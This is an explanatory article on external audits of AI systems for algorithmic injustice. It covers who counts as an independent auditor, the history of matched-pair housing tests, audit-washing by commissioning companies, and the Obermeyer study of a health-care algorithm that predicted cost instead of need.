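# External audits of AI systems and how they test for algorithmic injustice

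## What counts as an external audit

In an external audit of an AI system, people outside the organisation that built or runs the system examine it to hold someone to account for what it does. Auditors have examined software that screens job applicants, predicts which defendants will reoffend, compares faces with police photographs and chooses who sees a housing advertisement. They often look for algorithmic injustice, meaning wrongful disadvantage that a system causes or deepens for a group of people, whether or not it shows up as a statistical gap between groups.

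The word "audit" has associations from accounting that do not quite fit AI. A company under financial audit has to hand over its records. AI auditors mostly have no right to such records and work from the outside without the company's cooperation, as the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). They also lack settled rules. The four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum reported in *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors can enter the market with no check on their quality. The regulators concluded that an audit without agreed standards can give advice but not assurance.

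### The model and what surrounds it

A model is the trained component of an AI system. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a CV, and returns a score, a label or some text. The system is the whole product that people encounter, including the model, the data fed into it, the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no, and often a member of staff who reads the result. The organisation around the system decides where to use it and what happens when somebody complains.

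The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of the US Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had ignored its advice to accept only matches with 99% confidence in public safety work. The ACLU answered that it had used the product's default setting of 80%, and that real users would probably do the same. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) uses the episode to argue that audits are most meaningful when they test actual conditions of use rather than ideal ones. That seems right, because whether someone is wrongly arrested depends on how police use the model as well as on the model itself.

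Conversely, a hiring manager who receives a balanced shortlist from a carefully tested model can still choose unfairly from it. The DRCF therefore treats the algorithm as one part of a wider "decision architecture" that includes human review. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of the same mistake in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers the safety and security of the most capable AI systems rather than discrimination. They call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system by one of its components.

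### A definition in four parts

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit goal. They used this definition to select 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, which they compared with the work of journalists, law firms, consultants, governments and campaigners.

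*Independent assessment* means that the assessors are operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system. Employees of the same company can qualify if they are sufficiently separate from that team. An external audit also requires the auditors to come from outside the organisation.

An *identified target* is a concrete, named object, ideally a product in use. Birhane and colleagues also accept stand-ins. One audit of Proctorio, a company that sells software for monitoring exams, tested OpenCV, the open-source software underlying the commercial product. A stand-in is sometimes all an outsider can get, but the company can then reply that its own version behaves differently.

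The *articulated expectations* are the standards the auditor holds the system to, such as a statute, a numerical threshold, or a published principle. Without such a standard, an auditor can report that a system rejects six in ten applicants but cannot conclude whether it treats applicants as it should.

*Accountability* is the hardest of the four to define. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses a standard account from the study of government, in which an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 gave 25 barons the right to bring complaints to the king and to use force if he did not redress them. Most AI auditors can supply the information, but the sanction usually has to come from a court, a regulator, customers or the press. The definition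 of an audit therefore requires only that auditors aim at accountability.

Suppose researchers train a small model on a public dataset and show that a new technique narrows the gap in its error rates between men and women. This is not an audit, because the model exists only in the paper and no one is accountable for it. Birhane and colleagues excluded studies of hypothetical models, as well as abstract work on fairness, for which they cite the 2012 theoretical paper *Fairness Through Awareness*.

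Journalism can qualify as an external audit. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and found that it falsely flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white ones. The journalists had no tie to Northpointe, they examined a named target, and their purpose was accountability. They set their own standard, that mistaken flags should not fall more heavily on one race. The definition allows this because it requires auditors to state a standard but does not require the company to accept it. A study can also qualify without using the word "audit".

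Many audits meet the definition but are weak, including some that companies commission from consultants. HireVue, which sells assessments of job candidates, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to examine its tools for early-career and campus hiring. ORCAA read documentation and interviewed people inside and outside the company. The work counts as an audit because an outside firm examined a named target for bias. But HireVue commissioned it, set its scope, and put the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The report found no "bias", but according to Vecchione and colleagues it gave no details of the data behind that finding. Readers cannot tell which populations the conclusion covers.

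### Who counts as external

Researchers disagree about whether ORCAA's work for HireVue was an external audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) sorts auditors by their relation to the organisation they audit. First-party auditors are its own staff, second-party auditors are its contractors, and third-party auditors have no contract with it. Under this scheme, ORCAA is a second-party auditor and ProPublica is a third-party auditor. Birhane and colleagues classify anyone with a contractual relationship to the target as an internal auditor and only those without one as external.

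Under the stricter usage, the audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are not external. The Act obliges very large online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, and 19 providers published their first reports at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Birhane and colleagues class these "independent auditors" as internal. Two campaigning organisations, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, take nearly the same view in *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, where they call the audits "mandatory second-party audits". The law uses "independent" in another sense. Under its detailed rules, available on EUR-Lex, auditors must meet conditions on conflicts of interest, and platforms should take particular care that their auditors do not also supply them with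 non-audit services. An auditor can meet these conditions and still depend on the platform for its next contract.

The contract matters because auditors can be compromised when the audited company selects, pays or employs them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found clear precedents for this in older kinds of auditing. The label "third-party audit" can also mislead the public. The hiring-software company pymetrics used it to promote a study of its product, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many members of the research community where the study appeared protested in an open letter.

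Yet the same study shows that a contract can give auditors better access. Wilson and Mislove, the academics on the study, examined pymetrics' code, which an uninvited auditor would rarely see. Auditors without a contract choose their own scope and publish what they like, but they struggle to get information and have little protection if the company retaliates. Although Birhane and colleagues draw a sharp line, they conclude that the type of auditor is not the main factor in an audit's impact, so the categories should not be read as grades of quality.

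An external audit is done from outside the organisation, so a hired consultancy and an uninvited journalist are both external auditors. They differ in whether they have a contract with the *audited party*, which is the developer, vendor or user organisation whose system the auditor examines. A *contracted audit* is an external audit under such a contract, and the audited party usually selects and pays the auditor. An *independent audit* is an external audit by someone the audited party has not hired. Evaluation by the audited party's own staff is *internal testing*.

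| Who examines the system | Term | Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the organisation that builds or runs it | Internal testing | First-party audit | Internal audit, if the staff are separate enough from the builders |
| A firm or researcher under contract with the audited party | Contracted audit | Second-party audit | Internal audit |
| A journalist, academic, campaign group or regulator with no such contract | Independent audit | Third-party audit | External audit |

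Real cases don't always fit neatly into one of these rows. For instance, a government may choose and pay the auditor, which removes much of the concern about financial independence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence on three separate scales: the auditor's relation to the audited party, the technology the two share, and the evidence the auditor works from. The second scale reflects a newer concern that an auditor who checks an AI system with the help of the same underlying AI may share its blind spots, even if the auditor is financially independent.

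### From housing tests to algorithms

External audits predate the software they now test. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups in the United States worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination in their own towns. Residents of Burlington, Iowa, began one such "community self-survey" on 5 October 1949. In *The Burlington Self-Survey in Human Relations*, Sanders traces the idea to an African American college student, who asked a white woman to help win over white residents. The organisers then asked Fisk University to help design and carry out the survey.

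In these surveys, residents trained by the researchers did the interviewing, in person or by telephone. Civil rights had no statutory protection yet, so the groups had no law to enforce and needed facts to persuade people. Some groups met with the organisations they had studied to discuss the results. Participation was also a goal in itself, on the theory that people trust and act on knowledge they have gathered themselves.

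After civil-rights laws were passed, the tests became a way to check whether people obeyed them. The best-known were large-scale audits of the housing market in the 1970s, which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored together with community groups and local researchers. In the basic design, two people of different races, matched as closely as possible in age, appearance and background story, approach the same landlord or agent about a home, and each records the response. One pair proves little, because a difference in treatment may have another cause. Over many pairs, though, consistently worse treatment of the Black testers is very hard to explain by anything except race. The housing audits showed discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country and influenced federal policy.

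The method had known weaknesses. No two people match perfectly, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. Social scientists increasingly replaced testers with matched letters and résumés, which gave them tighter control and larger samples. Vecchione and colleagues think this change had a drawback, because the community groups dropped out of the work along with the testers.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Its opening example was SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and later tuned to favour its own flights. When the US Congress asked about this, the airline's president said that the preference was the reason for building the system. Travel agents and competitors had noticed the bias because the top result was so often an inferior flight. Detecting subtler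 bias would require systematic testing, especially on a site that shows each user something different.

The move to platforms changed the aim of the audit. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was and cared little about any particular landlord. Sandvig and colleagues argued that an algorithm audit would normally target one named company, because each platform needs its own testing software and some markets are dominated by a single firm. Google's share of web searches, for example, was as high as 98% in some countries. Such an audit resembles investigative reporting more than a survey, and the company is likely to oppose it.

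Sandvig and colleagues described five designs:

- reading the platform's code
- collecting what ordinary users see, through surveys or shared data
- sending the platform automated queries and recording the answers ("scraping")
- writing programs that pose as users ("sock puppets")
- recruiting large numbers of people to act as testers

Audits that use sock puppets or recruited testers closely resemble the housing tests. The other three designs are not experiments in the same sense, and the paper acknowledges that calling them all audits stretches the term.

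Other researchers broadened the term further. Vecchione and colleagues found that by 2021 "algorithmic audit" could mean almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including reverse engineering, a check that a procedure ran as promised, an ordinary accuracy score, or a measure of political balance in a news feed. The term now covered studies that reveal less about causes. A matched housing test can attribute a difference in treatment to race because the testers differ in little else, while a comparison of outcomes or error rates between two groups shows that the groups fare differently but not why.

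The word "audit" now covers contradictory practices. Metaxa describes an AI audit as a way to learn how a system works without access to its internals, whereas Brundage and colleagues include deep access to non-public information in their definition. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "audit" in laws and policies may mean either a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders. Most of the "system integration audits" (audits of whole AI systems) reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) had no external, independent auditor.

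Even the studies that Birhane and colleagues included in their collection lean towards measurement. Among those that examined products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of the abstracts mention bias in some form and 14% mention accountability. A study can pursue an aim without naming it in the abstract, but the gap fits the complaint that much academic auditing stops at measurement.

### The four stages

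Producing the number is one of four stages in the sequence that Birhane and colleagues describe. Not every audit goes through all of them.

An audit begins with *finding the harm*, which means identifying the system, the people affected and the kind of wrong. Often the first sign is a complaint from someone affected. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's although they had access to the same assets, and many others replied with similar stories. The replies were not a random sample, but they were enough to prompt an investigation by New York's Department of Financial Services, which eventually cleared Apple of wrongdoing. Such complaints help auditors decide where to look, but they are poor evidence of what an audit will find.

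The next step is *setting the standard*. The standard can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring. Under that rule, a group's selection rate warrants scrutiny if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often. A looser standard makes it easier for the audited party to claim that it passed.

The auditor then *measures* what the system does. The methods may include statistics, interviews, document review or forensic work on devices, depending on the harm and on what the auditor can access. Measurement can happen before a system goes into use, during a limited trial, or once it is in use. Independent auditors mostly have to wait until it is in use, when people may already have been harmed.

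The last step is *communicating* the result to people who can act on it, whether the audited party, a regulator or the public. Kun discusses a longer, seven-stage version of the sequence and compares it with the general account of accountability. The seven stages do not include one in which the auditors and the audited party argue over the findings, or one in which somebody changes the system.

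## How external audits differ from a developer's own testing

A developer can test an AI system before anyone depends on it, examine every part of it, and repair or drop it if the results are bad. Outside auditors usually get access after launch and see much less of the system. But auditors who have no contract with the developer can investigate questions the developer would rather avoid and publish the answers.

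| | Internal testing | Contracted audit | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | From the first plans onwards | Whenever the audited party agrees | Mostly after launch |
| Access | Training data, code, staff, unreleased versions | Whatever the contract allows | Usually only the system's outputs |
| Choice of question | The developer's | Negotiated, or set by the audited party | The auditor's |
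| Publication | The developer decides | The audited party often has a say | The auditor decides |
| Incentive | To launch a product and avoid trouble | To keep the client | To find something worth reporting |

Independent auditors have interests of their own. *Outsider Oversight* warns that academics may pick questions for novelty rather than importance to the people affected.

### Testing from the inside

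In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for what they call an internal audit. A dedicated team of employees follows a product from the first plans to the launch decision and checks it against the company's own ethical principles. The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented products, a tool that screens for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

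In the *scoping* stage, the auditors hardly work with the system itself. They ask what it is for, whom it will affect and how similar products have fared, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. An ethics board with a range of viewpoints, including those of marginalised groups, should review the plan, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. The stakes are low for the photo booth, but a faulty child abuse screening tool can lead to a death or break up a family.

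During *mapping*, the auditors work out who built which part, interview the engineers and begin a list of ways the system could fail. They can spot some of these failures without statistics. For example, false alarms from the child abuse tool could overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered. The smile detector could exclude autistic customers, or people whose culture treats a photograph as a formal occasion.

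*Artifact collection* means gathering the system's documents. These should include a model card, which describes how a model was built and how it behaves for different groups, and a datasheet, which does the same for a dataset. If documents are missing, the auditors may be able to make the product team write them. The smile detector's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under, which is a good reason to check how well the detector works for older customers.

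In *testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed. They feed the smile detector confusing images. They run varied profiles through the child abuse tool to see whether it has learned associations with race or social class. Then they rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and write a plan with the engineers. The photo booth team might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The child abuse project might stall, or the company might cancel it.

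Outsiders can do some of this work, such as the social impact assessment and parts of the testing. But they can rarely inspect the training data, and they cannot change the design or stop a launch. An independent auditor who found the same fault in the photo booth could only report it, and by then the booth would have turned customers away.

But the employees who carry out an internal audit don't hold all these powers themselves. They advise managers, who make the decisions. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and they warn against audits that merely manage its reputation. They also don't specify how close two groups' error rates must be for a system to pass, so in practice the company decides.

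Findings that threaten a company's plans put internal researchers in a difficult position. According to *Outsider Oversight*, Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, a technology that later proved critical to its products. The press coverage it cites concerns Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the internal audit procedure. (Google has said that she resigned.)

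Access to training data may also be less useful than it seems when a model has many uses. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that researchers still know little about how development choices lead to unfair outcomes later. Those outcomes depend on the setting. For example, speech recognition makes more errors with African American Vernacular English, and those errors matter far more if a court uses the software to produce its official transcripts. The supplier of a general-purpose model may not know that a court is using it, so there may be no single insider who sees the whole system. Raman and colleagues therefore want suppliers to disclose who receives their models, and they want the companies that build products on those models to test the products in context.

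### What developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers and outsiders have reported about foundation models, the general models that other products build on. It covers 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and in the remaining 20 a developer evaluated its own model alongside other companies' models.

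The researchers scored each source on seven topics:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance between groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A source scored 0 on a topic if it reported no evaluation and 1 if it mentioned one only vaguely. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result, such as a benchmark percentage, but explained little of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test and put the result in context. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same score to 85% of them.

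Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Of the 186 release reports, 125 contained no evaluation of bias and 121 contained no evaluation of unequal performance.

Part of the gap between the averages comes from how the study counts. A release report that ignores bias scores 0, whereas an outside paper is included only if it evaluates something. The study's quarterly averages imply that the 61 release reports that did address bias scored about 2.1 on that topic. So developers who report on bias often give concrete results, but two-thirds of release reports don't mention it. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a badly designed test can score 3 if it is fully described. And a developer that reports no result may still have run a test and kept the result private.

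Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias had declined over time. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. The decline was uneven, with the average score for bias falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rising to 1.09 in the third, when the sample contained only 11 models. Developers also publish some results late. OpenAI released fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model, when many people were already using it.

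The researchers also interviewed ten people, most of them at companies or non-profits that build or evaluate models. One company employee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company downplayed it in the current political climate. The employee added that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others blamed a shortage of staff or of meaningful tests. An academic thought that companies focus on toxic output because it embarrasses them, and that they see less risk to their reputation in bias or unequal performance. Ten interviews are too few to represent the industry, but the explanations fit the pattern in the reports.

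Outside evaluators cannot fill every gap in what developers report. The study found no outside evaluations of the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and only 8% of release reports covered them. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer to disclose how many people it used, in which countries and for which tasks. The same is true of the origin of the training data, the cost of the model and its infrastructure. Outside evaluators also favour popular models, most of them American or Chinese, so a less prominent model may get little scrutiny from anyone.

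### A system card from 2026

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran on it. In one of its 2026 system cards, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, devotes about six pages to "Bias and integrity evaluations". These cover political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people.

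Only the benchmark deals directly with social groups such as races or genders. This heading has no entry for whether the model works equally well for different groups of users, or whether it would rate two job applicants differently if they differed only in race or sex. A good benchmark score cannot settle either question, because a model might avoid stereotypes in short test questions and still rank CVs unfairly.

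Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the "lens" through which the company trains Claude and evaluates it for bias. Anthropic's test that year scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94% (Fortune, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic published figures that put two competitors ahead of its own model, so it would be unfair to dismiss the test as advertising.

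The test nonetheless measures fairness between political viewpoints, not between social groups. Fortune links the companies' interest in it to the Trump administration's procurement rules and to a climate in which complaints of political bias can hurt a business. Someone worried about discrimination in hiring needs a different test, and cannot count on the developer to choose it.

Anthropic does cite outside evaluators on other subjects. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it supports its risk assessment with testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Reuel and colleagues excluded such cooperative evaluations from their data because the evaluations covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

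### What payment does to auditors

A developer has a conflict of interest when it tests its own system. Evidence from older kinds of auditing, reviewed in *Outsider Oversight*, suggests that an outside firm hired by the developer often has the same conflict.

In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firms did. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the result to differences between the firms.

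Letting the audited party choose its auditor has a similar effect. Car owners who can pick their own inspectors tend to pick lenient ones, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their car, so stations have a reason to pass cars that should fail. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings, accounting and supplier inspections.

Auditors may also be lenient with a client because they hope to sell it other services. The energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many people think those fees, and Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, helped Enron overstate its profits by $1.5 billion. The scandal led the US Congress to create a body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

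Familiarity, like money, can make auditors more lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But auditors who know a company well also know where to look, and that knowledge is lost when companies are forced to change auditors. Studies of mandatory rotation have produced mixed results. The evidence on auditors selling extra services is also mixed. One study found that these sales did not affect the quality of independent expert reports for companies facing a takeover.

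None of these studies concerns AI. AI auditors probably face at least as much pressure, because they may have to agree the standard with the client, whereas an emissions inspector works to a fixed limit. In the pymetrics study, for instance, the company helped frame the academics' questions. *Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. It argues that an audit may be no different in practice from the company auditing itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, controls the scope and access, and faces few obligations afterwards.

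### HireVue and "audit-washing"

HireVue's use of the ORCAA report shows how a company can overstate the result of an audit it commissioned. According to the German Marshall Fund, HireVue marketed its hiring product as having passed a civil rights audit. But *Outsider Oversight* points out that ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue announced the result through its own public relations channels, and the non-disclosure agreement made it hard to check the announcement against the report.

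The audit gave the public little reason to believe that HireVue's tools didn't discriminate, although this doesn't mean that they did. *Outsider Oversight* also relays a criticism that HireVue promoted fairness while diverting attention from harder questions, including whether its product was valid. Validity matters to applicants as well as fairness, because software that picked candidates at random would show no consistent gap between groups but would still reject people for no good reason.

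The German Marshall Fund uses "audit-washing" for cases in which a company takes credit for an inadequate audit, much as "greenwashing" refers to empty environmental claims. False assurance can excuse the harm that the audit was supposed to reduce. The Fund gives a privacy example, an assessment that Google submitted to a US regulator. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of Google's services during the period it covered. Assessments of this type compare a company with its own goals, which makes them easier to pass than an audit against an outside standard.

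A company can use an auditor's reputation to support its own claims, even if it never hired that auditor. The face recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under the ACLU's method, which the ACLU had used to test Amazon's product on members of Congress. *Outsider Oversight* notes that the claim did not address the legal challenges over how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces.

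Auditors can be critical of a company that pays them. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former ACLU official, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their final 89-page report, published in 2020, called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". The German Marshall Fund says the auditors had the necessary independence but treats the case as a warning. Nothing obliged Facebook to act on the findings, and its chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

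The most useful difference between the two cases is what the public could read. Anyone could compare Facebook's statements with what the auditors wrote. A claim to have passed an audit deserves little weight if the report is secret. If the report is public, the claim deserves only as much weight as the report's scope supports.

### The case for working with the company

Defenders of contracted audits reply that an outsider who refuses to cooperate with the developer may miss the cause of a problem, or the problem itself. A test of outputs can show that a system rejects more women than men, but auditors often need documents and interviews to discover that the developers trained it on the wrong data or that a manager ignored a warning.

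*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes "assurance", in which outside experts work with an organisation throughout a system's life. The experts interview everyone from managers to affected communities, rate each stage against a list of good practices and recommend improvements. Kim and colleagues regard audits as later, more punitive and more focused on outcomes than assurance.

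The researchers tried the method on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but the researchers were applying their own method, and two cases cannot show that it catches what an uninvited auditor would miss. They also count an auditor as a "third party" if the auditor is outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which is a weaker condition than having no contract with the organisation.

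ORCAA had a contract to audit HireVue but did not independently evaluate the data or the models. A contract allows the company to give an auditor access, but the company decides how much. The argument from access is therefore weak unless the auditor negotiated real access and the freedom to publish.

Many researchers see internal and external audits as complementary. Raji and colleagues expect internal audits to leave a trail of documents that outsiders can use later. *Outsider Oversight* criticizes company-controlled audits, but it accepts that internal audits have value and objects only to relying on them alone.

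Face recognition shows that auditors with access to a system can still miss disparities if they don't test for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests face recognition algorithms that companies provide through a special interface, but for years it did not measure differences between demographic groups. *Outsider Oversight* credits *Gender Shades*, an independent audit of commercial face-analysis products by researchers without such an arrangement, with prompting the institute to start measuring them. When the institute compared groups in 2019, it found that some were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

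## Deciding which injustice to test for

Auditors have to decide which injustice they suspect before they design a test, because an audit can find only the kind it is designed to detect. The US government's early tests of face recognition showed this.

Laws often don't specify which injustice an audit should test for. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights". The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, points out that such a broad standard lets whoever sets the scope stick to the issues that threaten the company least. Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, has said she would never audit Facebook as a whole, because its harms are too diffuse for any simple template. An audit is more manageable when it tests one system for one suspected wrong against one group of people.

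### Five kinds of injustice

A system *treats like cases differently* if two people who match in every relevant respect get different results because of their race, sex or membership of some other group. Vecchione and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool did not need applicants' sex as a separate input, because the CVs indicated it. To demonstrate this wrong, an auditor needs pairs of inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, and a way to run both through the system. Such tests provide strong but narrow evidence. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, warn that few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name, so these experiments can underestimate discrimination.

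A neutral rule can produce unequal outcomes. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a hypothetical bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears when the bank compares applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but minority applicants do worse on those measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would object that it adds to racial inequality in wealth. An auditor can establish the gap from records of who applied and who got a loan, but can't determine from them whether it is unjust, because that depends on which factors a lender may fairly use.

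A test of outcomes cannot replace a test of treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes how a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out. The overall rates then look equal, even though the model applies different logic to each group.

A system can also *make more errors for one group*. A student reported on Twitter that the video-call software Zoom kept removing a Black colleague's head when he used a virtual background, which suggested that it was bad at detecting darker skin. To test for this, an auditor needs cases from each group with known correct answers. These are easy to get for faces but much harder for hiring, because an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. The people in these cases must also resemble those the system will be used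 on, or its error rates may differ in practice.

A system with *the wrong objective* can be consistent and accurate but still unjust, because it predicts the wrong thing. The auditor has to find out what the developers trained the system to predict, then get a separate measure of what it ought to predict. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for medicine, includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

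Finally, people may have *no way to contest a decision*. During the Covid-19 lockdown, exam-monitoring software flagged a university student for cheating, and her professor failed her and reported her. According to *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?*, she appealed, and within days the professor apologised and the university restored her grade. Without an appeal, the mistake would have stood, even if such mistakes were rare. An auditor testing for this injustice needs to know whether people find out about decisions, whether they can reach someone with the authority to change them, and how often that person does. The evidence comes more from interviews and appeal records than from running the model. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on medical AI, describes dismissing people's concerns about an algorithm as an injustice in itself.

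### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. They worked with a large academic hospital, which gave them a rare combination of the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records. Their main sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

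The software calculated a patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

The manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more to treat, the programmes exist partly to save money, and the rest of the industry did the same.

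Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, as they should have been if the score measured need. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

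The cause was a difference in spending. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage could not explain the gap. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination by doctors and mistrust of the health system. Because Black patients had received less care, the software gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients, which made them less likely to be offered more care.

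The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues separately tested the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need by training new models on the hospital's data. When the model predicted cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted chronic conditions, 26.7% were. The better objective nearly doubled the share but did not produce the simulation's rise to 46.5%, which Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute to the change in objective. Part of the difference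 is probably that the simulation used the illnesses patients actually had, whereas a model has to predict them.

An audit of how well the software predicted cost would have missed the problem. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By this test, the software treated the two groups almost identically. Its accuracy caused the harm, because care for Black patients cost less than care for equally sick white patients, so an accurate forecast of their costs understates their illness.

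A comparison of selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have concluded that white patients were disadvantaged. The injustice to Black patients appears only when the comparison accounts for how ill people were.

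*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covers a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The result therefore holds for this product well beyond one hospital, but other companies' products would need their own tests.

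### Injustice beyond a statistical gap

Obermeyer and colleagues treated the wrong objective as a fault that they could measure and repair. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane thinks this kind of approach leaves out much of what makes a system unjust. In *Algorithmic injustice* (2021), she argues that machine learning turns complicated and shifting social problems into mathematical ones, and so automates old patterns of discrimination. She proposes *relational ethics*, which understands people through their relationships and circumstances and gives priority to the experience of the groups that a system harms most. An earlier version of the argument, *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019), calls for a fundamental rethinking that goes beyond technical solutions.

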